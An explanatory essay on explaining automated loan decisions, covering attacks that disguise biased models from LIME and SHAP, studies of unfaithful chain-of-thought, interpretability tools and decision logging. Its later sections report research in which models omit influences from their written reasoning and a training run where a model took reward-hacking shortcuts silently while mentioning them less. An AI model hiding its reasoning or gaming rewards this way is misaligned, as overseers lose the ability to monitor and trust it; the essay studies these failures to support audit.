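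The theorem does not cover the loan example, whose two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, all of which the lender can check. It also does not apply if the lender forces predicted risk to rise with debt, because the direction of the effect is then known in advance. With any model, the lender can also change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if a model's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether it responds to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. This is a strong reason to offer counterfactuals rather than attributions when an applicant asks what to do next.

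### A biased model that looked innocent

The explanations discussed so far were ambiguous or easy to misread, but nobody had tried to make them deceptive. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues deliberately built models that discriminated by race or sex when judging real people. LIME and SHAP explain a model partly by running it on artificial cases, and the models did not discriminate on those cases.

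The researchers used three datasets, including records of 6,172 Florida defendants and 1,000 German loan applicants. In the basic version of the attack, a harmless input replaced race as the main reason given for 100% of the defendants tested with LIME and 84% of those tested with SHAP. Sex was no longer the main reason for 91% of the loan applicants with LIME and 85% with SHAP. The attack worked less well on SHAP when the researchers used two harmless inputs, because SHAP must divide the whole score among the inputs and still attributed part of it to race.

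*SHLIME* (2025) proposes an explanation method meant to resist this kind of attack. A simpler defence is for an auditor to ignore the explanations and count the decisions by race. The original court model labelled every African American defendant high-risk and nobody else, and the disguised versions matched its decisions on 91% to 100% of real cases, so a table of results by race would have revealed the discrimination. A lender that wants to show it does not discriminate should publish or submit such a table, because explanations that show no bias prove little.

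### Choosing a convenient explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering a customer who may sue. In an adversarial setting, the party that writes the explanation has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the comparison data and the model, so a lender can get the explanations it wants without rigging its model.

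On the German credit data, a typical complex model allowed a choice of more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. When logistic regression replaced boosted trees, fewer than half of one applicant's counterfactuals still worked. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction for 94% of patients, yet their SHAP explanations for a shared prediction could differ. A bank that disliked an explanation could switch to another defensible model to get a different one.

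Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that a fixed, documented procedure removes much of this freedom. The lender would choose its method, comparison group, settings and wording rules before it refused anyone, apply them to every applicant, and record any later change and the reason for it. It could no longer pick whichever reason suited it for each refusal, and an examiner could rerun the procedure to check that the lender had followed it.

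This answers the worry about individual cases well, but the lender could still choose a convenient procedure at the start. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner with the code and data can rule out direct manipulation, but add that the examiner has no correct explanation to compare the results with and would learn more by testing the model's decisions. One solution is for a supervisor to choose the comparison group. Another is for the lender to calculate reasons under several groups and list every input that comes first in any of them.

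A lender with a readable scorecard also has some of this freedom, because Regulation B lets it choose between comparison groups. But an examiner can read the scorecard's points directly. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

### When people can see the formula

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help its reader. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its prediction, and the model used either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

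People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, although following them would have improved their estimates.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing a large mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the wrong price than those who could not.

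The researchers suspected that information overload made people miss the odd layout. In the last experiment, they added a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the gap between the groups essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A lender could likewise flag unusual applications and ask loan officers for their own view before they see the score.

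Longer calculations are also harder to follow. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports that 1,000 participants became less accurate at working out a readable model's output as the number of operations increased.

These results are consistent with the pneumonia case, in which researchers found a dangerous rule about asthma by reading a model. Those researchers were experts with plenty of time, and they were looking for faults in the model as a whole. A loan officer with forty files to review is more like the people pricing apartments.

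### Trials with clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised study with 457 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the patients' chest x-rays.

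| | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, and that difference could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could therefore see that the model was relying on the wrong information, but they still did badly.

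This is over-reliance, which Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define as relying on a model when it is less accurate than the person. Under-reliance is ignoring a model when it is more accurate. The researchers asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a foetus from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. With only ten clinicians, the second improvement could easily be due to chance.

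The effect also varied widely between clinicians. With explanations, one clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, but clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved. Nicolson and colleagues note that an earlier study of prescribing found no such link, so asking users whether explanations helped cannot replace measuring their performance.

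Other recent studies also found that most of the benefit came from the prediction itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with help from an AI. Adding explanations or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference to accuracy, although people who saw probabilities did slightly better. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came on questions the AI had got wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed.

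*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found better diagnostic performance in 23 of the 34 studies that measured it and no change in four. In one study, explanations that showed similar examples raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, on brain surgery, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the clinicians received AI assistance and explanations together. Many of the studies used before-and-after comparisons, so gains that came from the prediction could be wrongly attributed to the explanations.

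A better comparison varies both the explanation and whether the AI is right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes such a study, in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that people find very reassuring. Explanations can help, but a team cannot assume a format that worked for radiologists will work for its own reviewers.

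### Tests that a team can run

A team usually doesn't know the true reasons for a complex model's outputs, but it can create cases where it does. The lender could copy its model and add 15 points to the score of everyone from one postcode. It would then explain 100 refusals caused by the extra points and 100 refusals of applicants from other areas. If the postcode appears in 90 of the first hundred explanations and 5 of the second, the method is detecting the fault. If it appears equally often in both, the method is no better than guessing. The lender should also plant a fault that depends on two inputs together, because attributions are least reliable for such faults.

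Another quick check is to retrain the model on shuffled outcomes, so that it has nothing real to learn, and see whether the explanations change. When Bordt and colleagues tried this on breast-cancer data, the SHAP explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the model trained on random labels.

The lender can test stability by rerunning each explanation with a different random seed, then changing an input trivially, such as by £1 of income. Feature and rank agreement will show how often the main reasons change when the score barely changes. If a new seed changes the reasons, the method probably needs more samples. If retraining changes them, the cause may be correlated inputs, and each explanation may be faithful to its own version of the model.

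Input removal tests whether the named reasons matter. The lender replaces an input with an ordinary value, reruns the model and compares the change in score with the attribution. In the loan example, debt gets 0 points when the applicant is compared with approved borrowers who have high debt, but replacing her debt with an ordinary level lowers her score by 14 points, from 30% to 16%. The test would show that the letter citing only the missed payment leaves out her debt. The lender should remove near-duplicate inputs together, because removing only one of two similar debt figures may change the score little. It should also avoid impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, because the model may give odd scores for them.

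None of these tests shows whether reviewers benefit, so the team also needs a timed trial with the people who do the job. It can randomly assign loan officers to see the score alone or with an explanation, and give both groups old files in which some scores are wrong. The officers should work at their normal speed. The team should mainly measure how many wrong scores they catch, but also record how many correct ones they overturn and how long they take. Overall accuracy is a poor measure, because if the model is right 95% of the time, an officer who accepts every score will be 95% accurate.

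Such a trial needs more people than teams might expect. To distinguish a 40% catch rate from a 50% one, the lender needs roughly 390 judgements of wrong scores in each group, or 20 officers per group who each see 20 wrong scores. In practice, it needs somewhat more judgements, because those made by the same officer tend to be similar.

The team can also plant faults in the explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons attached to an AI's recommended doses in ten cases without telling the doctors. If loan officers in the same test are just as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are probably not using the reasons to check the score.

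Refusal letters need their own trial because all of these studies tested people who use a model's output, not people it is used to assess. The lender could give volunteers an invented financial history, a refusal letter and a file containing someone else's missed payment, then count how many notice the mistake. It could then compare a letter that mentions "payment history" with one that mentions "a missed payment in March".

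## Explaining decisions made by language models

A lender could give the refused applicant's whole file to a language model, a neural network that produces text, and ask it whether to make the loan. US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, but Regulation B would still require the lender to give her its reasons.

### Long files, varying answers and limited access

SHAP fits a loan file poorly. Even if the lender treats each page as a single input, a forty-page file has about a trillion combinations of pages. Sampling the combinations would help, but removing text can change what the rest means. Taking "not" out of "she did not miss a payment" reverses the sentence, so the result doesn't show how much the original fact counted. And if the applicant's debt appears on six pages, removing any one of them changes little.

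Language models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same file can produce different answers. Suppose a model refuses a loan applicant in 70% of runs on her real file, and in 40% when the lender removes a missed payment from it. With ten runs of each version, the lender could easily miss that difference, while fifty would usually be enough to show it.

Many teams also access the model only through a vendor's interface. They can still run counterfactual tests, as long as they change a fact everywhere it appears in the file and repeat each run.

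Asking the model why it refused her is easier, but Debevoise's lawyers warn that its answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". This weakens their comparison between a CV-scoring tool and a human interviewer. A language model can always list two main factors behind its decision, but somebody has to test whether those factors influenced it most.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often treat these steps as an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. About 22% of them relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

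Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint. Barez and colleagues report that in Anthropic's 2025 study, the reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

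More recently, Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models with downloadable parameters and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on a lender's files.

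How often the reasoning mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. A supposedly stolen answer key appeared in the reasoning in 79% of the cases where it influenced the answer, but a claim that the model had given the same answer before appeared in only 36%. A loan file that contains the lender's earlier refusal resembles the second kind of hint.

Young also searched for keywords about the hints and found them in about 87% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A loan officer who sees only the final answer could therefore miss an influence mentioned in the reasoning.

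Influences from documents are harder to spot in a model's reasoning than influences from the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 15 models received clues about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in text fetched by a software tool. Every model was more likely to follow the preference without recording a decision to do so in its reasoning when the clue was in fetched text. The difference ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points.

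The reasoning was also less likely to record the decision when the clue came from raw emails or notes instead of a plain summary. This may matter for lending because loan files consist largely of raw documents, but the study tested preferences, not facts about borrowers.

Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in silent influence between fetched text and user messages on seven models, but on four of them mainly by increasing silent influence from user messages. Longer reasoning is not a reliable fix either. Customers can choose how much some Gemini models reason, according to Google Cloud documentation. But when Gema and colleagues increased the equivalent setting on other models, silent influence fell on both GPT-OSS models and barely changed on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

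*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmark questions too, without planted hints. Barez and colleagues describe models that made an error in one step and then used the right figure later without mentioning a correction. For example, a model might calculate one side of a triangle as 16 and then add it to the others as 13. A careful reader can spot that kind of inconsistency, but not an influence that the reasoning leaves out.

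Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any short account of a huge calculation must leave something out. They found that giving the models more computation raised the share of hints mentioned to as much as 90% in some settings, and that an unmentioned hint could still affect the answer through the written steps.

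This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false account, but it helps a lender less, because Regulation B requires the lender to state the principal reasons for a refusal. If an earlier officer's note caused the refusal and the model's reasoning mentions only debt, a letter based on that reasoning will be wrong even if the model did take debt into account.

The lender could run its own version of the hint test by adding the sentence "I would decline this one" to 100 files that the model normally approves, and running each file several times. If the sentence causes 20 refusals and the written reasoning mentions it in eight of them, the reasoning left out this influence 60% of the time.

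### When training makes the reasoning look better

A lender that finds embarrassing reasons in the text may be tempted to train them away, but Google has published evidence that this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

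Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

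This was one small run, and the model never became a product. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, shortcuts came up in the model's reasoning about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. Anthropic's 2025 study found a related problem without this penalty. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, according to Young.

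Suppose a lender's compliance staff grade the model's explanations, give low marks to any that mention a postcode, and use the marks to train the model. The model can get better marks by no longer using postcodes or just by no longer mentioning them, and staff can't tell from the marks which has happened. Training a model to give presentable explanations can therefore make them less accurate. It is safer to leave the model's reasoning out of the grading, test whether postcodes change the decisions, and write the customer's letter separately, using reasons that somebody has checked.

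Future models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays reports that GPT-6 Astra makes limited use of recurrent depth, a technique that allows this. Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, fears that wider use could make written reasoning useless for monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving such monitoring is a core goal of the company's research.

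### Tracing the calculation inside the model

Researchers can also look for the reasons for a decision in the model's internal calculations. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps that led from one prompt to one output.

To draw the graph, the researchers first train a substitute for the parts of the model that are hardest to read. The substitute produces roughly the same results using "features", internal signals that people can often label, for example as "a number near 60". The researchers run the prompt through the model with this substitute in place and record which features affected which others. They can then check a supposed step by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

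In the best-known example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had correctly added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1. But Barez and colleagues explain that the trace showed the model had instead combined features that perform addition with others that work like a lookup table, including one for adding something near 36 to something near 60.

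In another case, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The written steps appeared to lead to 4, but the trace showed that the model had started from the suggested answer and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach it. A lender would want this kind of evidence if it suspected that an officer's note had determined the decision and the written reasons came afterwards.

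Tracing a real loan decision is much harder than tracing the response to a short prompt. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. If 50 words take three hours and the work grows in proportion to length, a 15,000-word loan file would take 900 hours.

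The graph also describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original through different steps. Suppressing features in the original model reduces this risk for the steps the researchers test.

Tracing requires the model's parameters, which customers who use a vendor's interface don't have. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces the release of software that draws these graphs for popular models with downloadable parameters. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library that its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models in the study of fetched text, has 1.6 trillion. For now, attribution graphs are more useful for investigating a suspected fault in a short prompt than for explaining thousands of refusals.

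### Language models built to be readable

Two groups have instead tried to build language models that people can read.

In an ordinary "dense" language model, almost every unit connects to many others, so it is hard to isolate the part that does a particular job. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a model's weights, the strengths of these connections, to be zero. They then looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that could perform each of several simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers disabled only the units in a circuit, the model performed badly on the task, which is good evidence that it had relied on them.

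*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models. But one weight can have different roles in different circuits, so a reader who understands each weight may still not understand a decision.

Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and OpenAI's researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. No lender could use one to assess a 40-page file. The researchers have also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that convert the internal signals of one into those of the other. This could eventually help people study a capable model through a readable counterpart, but they would have to show that the two work in the same way.

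*Steerling-8B* (2026), from the AI company Guide Labs, introduces a larger language model, with 8 billion parameters, that can trace each piece of text it generates to parts of the prompt, to concepts that people can understand, and to its training data. It resembles the concept bottleneck models for x-rays, except that the output is text. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. If the model recommended a refusal and listed "missed payment" as a concept, a reviewer could suppress that concept and see whether the recommendation changed.

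Guide Labs says Steerling performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that larger versions were both more capable and more readable. This is encouraging evidence that readability need not make a model less capable, but at 8 billion parameters Steerling is still small. It is also a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so a lender couldn't simply ask it to assess an application. Guide Labs released the software for running the model but not for training it, so outsiders cannot repeat the training.

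A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, questions whether the named concepts cause the output. It points out that training appears to reward the model for matching its internal signals to labelled concepts, which could make the model look readable even if something else drives its decisions. Suppressing concepts tests this directly. The documentation also lists a "small correction term", which suggests that the concepts do not account for the whole calculation. A reviewer should check how much the output changes without that term, just as engineers check a concept bottleneck model for leakage.

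### Extracting the facts and deciding separately

A lender can avoid having to explain a language model's decision by using the model only to fill in a form from the applicant's file, with a cited passage for each entry. People or simple rules then check the entries, and an interpretable model makes the decision.

In the loan example, the lender might define high debt as monthly repayments above 40% of income. The language model returns this form:

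| Field | Entry | Source in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | £3,000 | Payslip, page 6 |
| Monthly debt repayments | £1,350 | Loan statements, pages 11 and 14; transfers to her sister, page 19 |
| Missed payment in the past year | Yes, in March | Bank statement, page 17: "direct debit returned unpaid" |

Ordinary software confirms that each quotation appears on the cited page and divides £1,350 by £3,000 to get 45%. An employee reads five pages instead of forty. The four-row table from the start then gives a score of 30% for high debt and a missed payment, and the lender refuses the loan. The lender can tell the applicant exactly which facts it used. The same form always gives the same score, even if the language model would have phrased its opinion differently each time.

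Young describes a similar method for reasoning problems, called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into computer code and the code calculates the answer. The code shows exactly how the answer was calculated, but the translation can still be wrong, just as the form can contain errors in the lender's version.

The hardest error to notice is a missing fact. Suppose page 31 shows that the applicant earns another £600 a month from a second job, but the form omits it. Her actual income is £3,600 a month, her repayments are 37.5% of it, and her debt is not high. With the correct income, she would score 16% and get the loan. Every citation on the form is correct, so an employee who checks only the cited pages will approve a form that leads to the wrong decision.

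A quotation can also be accurate but misleading. The direct debit on page 17 did fail, but a letter on page 33 might show that the bank caused the failure and apologised. Without the missed payment, she would score 14%. Software that searches for the quoted words cannot detect that the quotation is misleading, and neither can a person who doesn't know about the letter.

The language model also makes judgements that look like facts. It counted the £200 a month that the applicant sends her sister as a debt repayment. If that money is a gift, her repayments are £1,150, or 38% of her income, and again her debt is not high. The model might treat such transfers as debts for some applicants and gifts for others, perhaps because of a name or the tone of a letter. The readable model would then apply the same rule to everyone, but to forms that the language model had filled in inconsistently. The research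 on fetched documents suggests that the written reasoning may not mention that the name or tone had an influence.

Missing facts and inconsistent judgements need different checks. To find missing facts, the lender can ask employees to fill in a sample of forms without seeing the model's version. If the model misses an income source in 2% of files, a sample of 50 has only about a 64% chance of including such a file, while a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. For inconsistent judgements, the lender can write a definition of debt that covers family transfers, then change the names in a set of files and see whether the entries change.

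Running the extraction several times will expose entries that change between runs, but not a mistake the model makes every time. The lender should also send the applicant her completed form before deciding. She knows about her second job and the bank's apology, and a form with three entries is much easier to correct than a 40-page file.

Leakage should be less of a problem than in a concept bottleneck model, as long as the language model never learns which entries improve predictions of default. If the lender trains it on repayment results to make the forms more predictive, the model could learn to mark borderline transfers as debts whenever something else in the file suggests risk. So the lender should grade the extraction only on whether the entries are correct.

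The design also discards anything that has no field on the form. This loss may be small in lending, where a few dozen facts usually cover most of what matters. It would be larger when a law firm assesses a job applicant's essay. The firm could ask the language model to extract "clear writing: yes or no", but that field contains most of the judgement the firm needed to explain.

### What a reviewer could check today

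| Approach | What a reviewer can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Whether the steps agree with each other and with the file, and how often they mention planted hints | Whether they omit something that influenced this decision |
| Attribution graphs | Some internal steps on short prompts, if the reviewer has the parameters | The rest of the calculation, and almost all of a long file |
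| Weight-sparse models | Whole circuits for simple tasks in small models | How a model capable of assessing a loan file works |
| Steerling-8B | Whether suppressing a named concept changes the output | Whether the named concepts account for the whole output |
| Extraction and a readable model | Every cited entry, and the whole calculation from the form to the decision | Missing facts, missing context and inconsistent judgements |

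Dividing the task is the best choice for a lender now, because ordinary employees can check most of it, even if a vendor owns the language model. The errors that remain concern what is in the file, so people can find them by reading it, while an error inside a neural network may be impossible to find.

If a team can't reduce a decision to a form, it can instead change facts in the case and rerun the model. The model's written reasoning can suggest which facts to change. If the reasoning cites a missed payment, but removing that payment barely changes how often the model refuses the application, the team should not give it as the main reason in the refusal letter.

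## Reconstructing unexpected behaviour from records

A team can change a fact in a case and rerun the model only if it still has the original case and the model used to decide it. One applicant in the first section scored 16% on Monday and 30% on Tuesday, and insisted that nothing in her finances had changed. The engineer who investigates has to find out what happened on each day, whether the lender can reproduce the two scores, and why they differed.

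A readable model helps mainly with the last of these. Anyone with the lender's four-row table can see that a jump from 16% to 30% means the model began to treat her debt as high. To find out where the debt figure came from, the engineer needs a decision record. Such a record is as useful for a neural network as for a scorecard. The engineer can then try to replay the decision by running the same model version on the recorded input and checking whether the output matches.

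### What to store for each decision

| What to store | What an engineer may be unable to settle without it |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs, with their source and time of arrival | Whether a data feed delivered a wrong figure |
| Transformed inputs, as the model received them | Whether the lender's own code turned a right figure into a wrong one |
| Model version, code version and settings | Which software to replay |
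| Score and the threshold in force | Whether the score changed or the limit did |
| Human overrides, with the name, time and reason | Whether the model or an employee decided |

Teams often keep the transformed inputs and throw away the raw ones. In the loan example, the raw inputs are the applicant's income and her list of loans, and the transformed input is "high debt: yes". A lender that stores only the transformed input can confirm that the model received this value but can't check whether it was correct.

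Thresholds matter because they usually sit outside the model. If the lender cut its limit from 20% to 15% overnight, someone who scored 16% on both days would get the loan on Monday and be refused on Tuesday, and analysing the model would not explain the difference. If an employee overrides a refusal and approves a borrower who scored 30%, but the lender stores only the approval, its validators may later conclude that the model approves such borrowers.

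Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through software tools, need longer records because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. The team should store the full prompts, including any standing instructions, each tool call with its reply, and the permissions the agent had at the time. It should also store the text of every document the agent retrieved, not just a link, because the linked page may change. If an agent sends a refusal letter that only an employee should send, the permissions show whether somebody gave it that power by mistake or it got round a restriction. The agent should not be able to edit these records.

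Software for long tasks often replaces the earlier part of an agent's history with a summary, a step called compaction. The complete history then differs from the context the model had when it acted. In a September 2026 assessment of security-test incidents, Anthropic asked a model at many points in a recorded run whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in near zero percent of its answers before one compaction and about 40% just after it. So a team should also store the summaries and mark where each one replaced earlier history.

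### Replaying the refusal after retraining

Suppose the applicant complains six months later, and the lender has retrained its model in the meantime. It kept these records:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (raw) | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Monthly loan repayments (raw) | £750 and £300 | £750 and £300 |
| Repayments as a share of income (transformed) | 35% | 45% |
| High debt, meaning above 40% (transformed) | No | Yes |
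| Recent missed payment | Yes | Yes |
| Code release | 41 | 42 |
| Model version | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 16% | 30% |

If the lender still has model version 3, the engineer can run it on Tuesday's transformed inputs and get 30%. The model therefore behaved as recorded, and the problem lies before it. Next she runs the raw inputs through each release of the code, and gets 30% again with release 42 but 16% with release 41. The applicant's data and the model are the same in both runs, so the new code is responsible. It counts the £300 loan twice because it appears in two credit agencies' files, which means the lender was wrong to refuse the applicant.

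A replay that started from the transformed inputs would have matched the recorded result and missed the error, because a match shows only that the steps the engineer reran produce that result.

Suppose the lender had deleted version 3, so the engineer runs Tuesday's inputs through the retrained version 4 instead. Version 4 gives people with both problems a score of 19%, just under the limit, so she finds that the applicant would now be eligible. She could easily conclude that the old model was too harsh and close the complaint without fixing the code that counted the loan twice.

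A careful engineer could still find the error from the record, since £1,050 is 35% of £3,000, not 45%. But she would struggle to say what version 3 would have done with the right figure if Monday's record didn't happen to show it. She could look for other applicants with ordinary debt and a missed payment whom version 3 had scored, which works with two yes-or-no inputs but rarely with thirty. She could also try to rebuild version 3 from the archived training data, code and random seed, although a small change in a software library may produce a slightly different model.

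Keeping the old model is much easier. A scorecard fits on a page, and even a large set of boosted trees usually takes up little space. The lender also has to keep the software environment that runs the model, because a model file is useless if no current program can open it.

With version 3 and a corrected release, the lender can rerun every application it has handled since release 42 and find the other people it wrongly refused.

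### Why a language model can differ at temperature zero

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using the same prompt at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

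The cause starts with rounding. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last digits.

Answers vary because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. A different order can change the rounding, while a fixed order always gives the same result. The software developer Simon Willison finds this account convincing and quotes its main conclusion, that nearly all such services give varying answers because their load varies. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then builds on a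 different text.

A lender that replays a decision when the service is quiet may therefore get a different result from the original run at a busy time, and it will have no record of how many other people were using the service. Rounding will hardly ever change the result if the model answers in one word and gives "refuse" a probability of 90%. But if the model first writes 2,000 words of reasoning, rounding could change an early choice between two almost equally likely words, and the reasoning that follows could reach a different conclusion.

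Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In the company's own test on a smaller model, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42, or by about 60%. Morph, which sells code-editing models, puts the overhead at about 34% in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). A lender that runs its own model on 100,000 applications a year can tolerate either slowdown, but both would be expensive for a vendor that serves millions of people. The lender must also have the fix in place when it makes the decision, because switching it on later would not recover the original answer.

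Without the fix, the stored output is the only reliable evidence of what the model wrote. Replays still show how typical that output was. If 98 of 100 replays also end in refusal, the decision was stable, but if only 55 do, her refusal was largely a matter of chance.

### Three faults behind one model name

Even an unchanged model version can run on faulty equipment. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described faults that had made several Claude models worse over the previous weeks.

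The first fault began on 5 August, when the company's systems sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The last began when a change to how the software picks tokens triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions.

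That bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations had run before it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed it on one model and suspected it on Sonnet 4. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but they removed the change there anyway. That seems right, because a team doesn't need proof of a cause before it undoes a risky change, as long as it keeps a copy of the old setup to study.

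The company also explained why it took weeks to connect users' complaints with its own changes. Its tests were too noisy to show the decline, and symptoms differed between platforms. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault.

A lender using Sonnet 4 to extract facts from loan files that August would have logged the same model name every day and seen nothing wrong. It should also store the vendor's identifier for each request, if there is one, so that the vendor can trace which server handled it. Running a small set of test files with known answers every day would let the lender detect problems itself.

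### Evidence that arrived late

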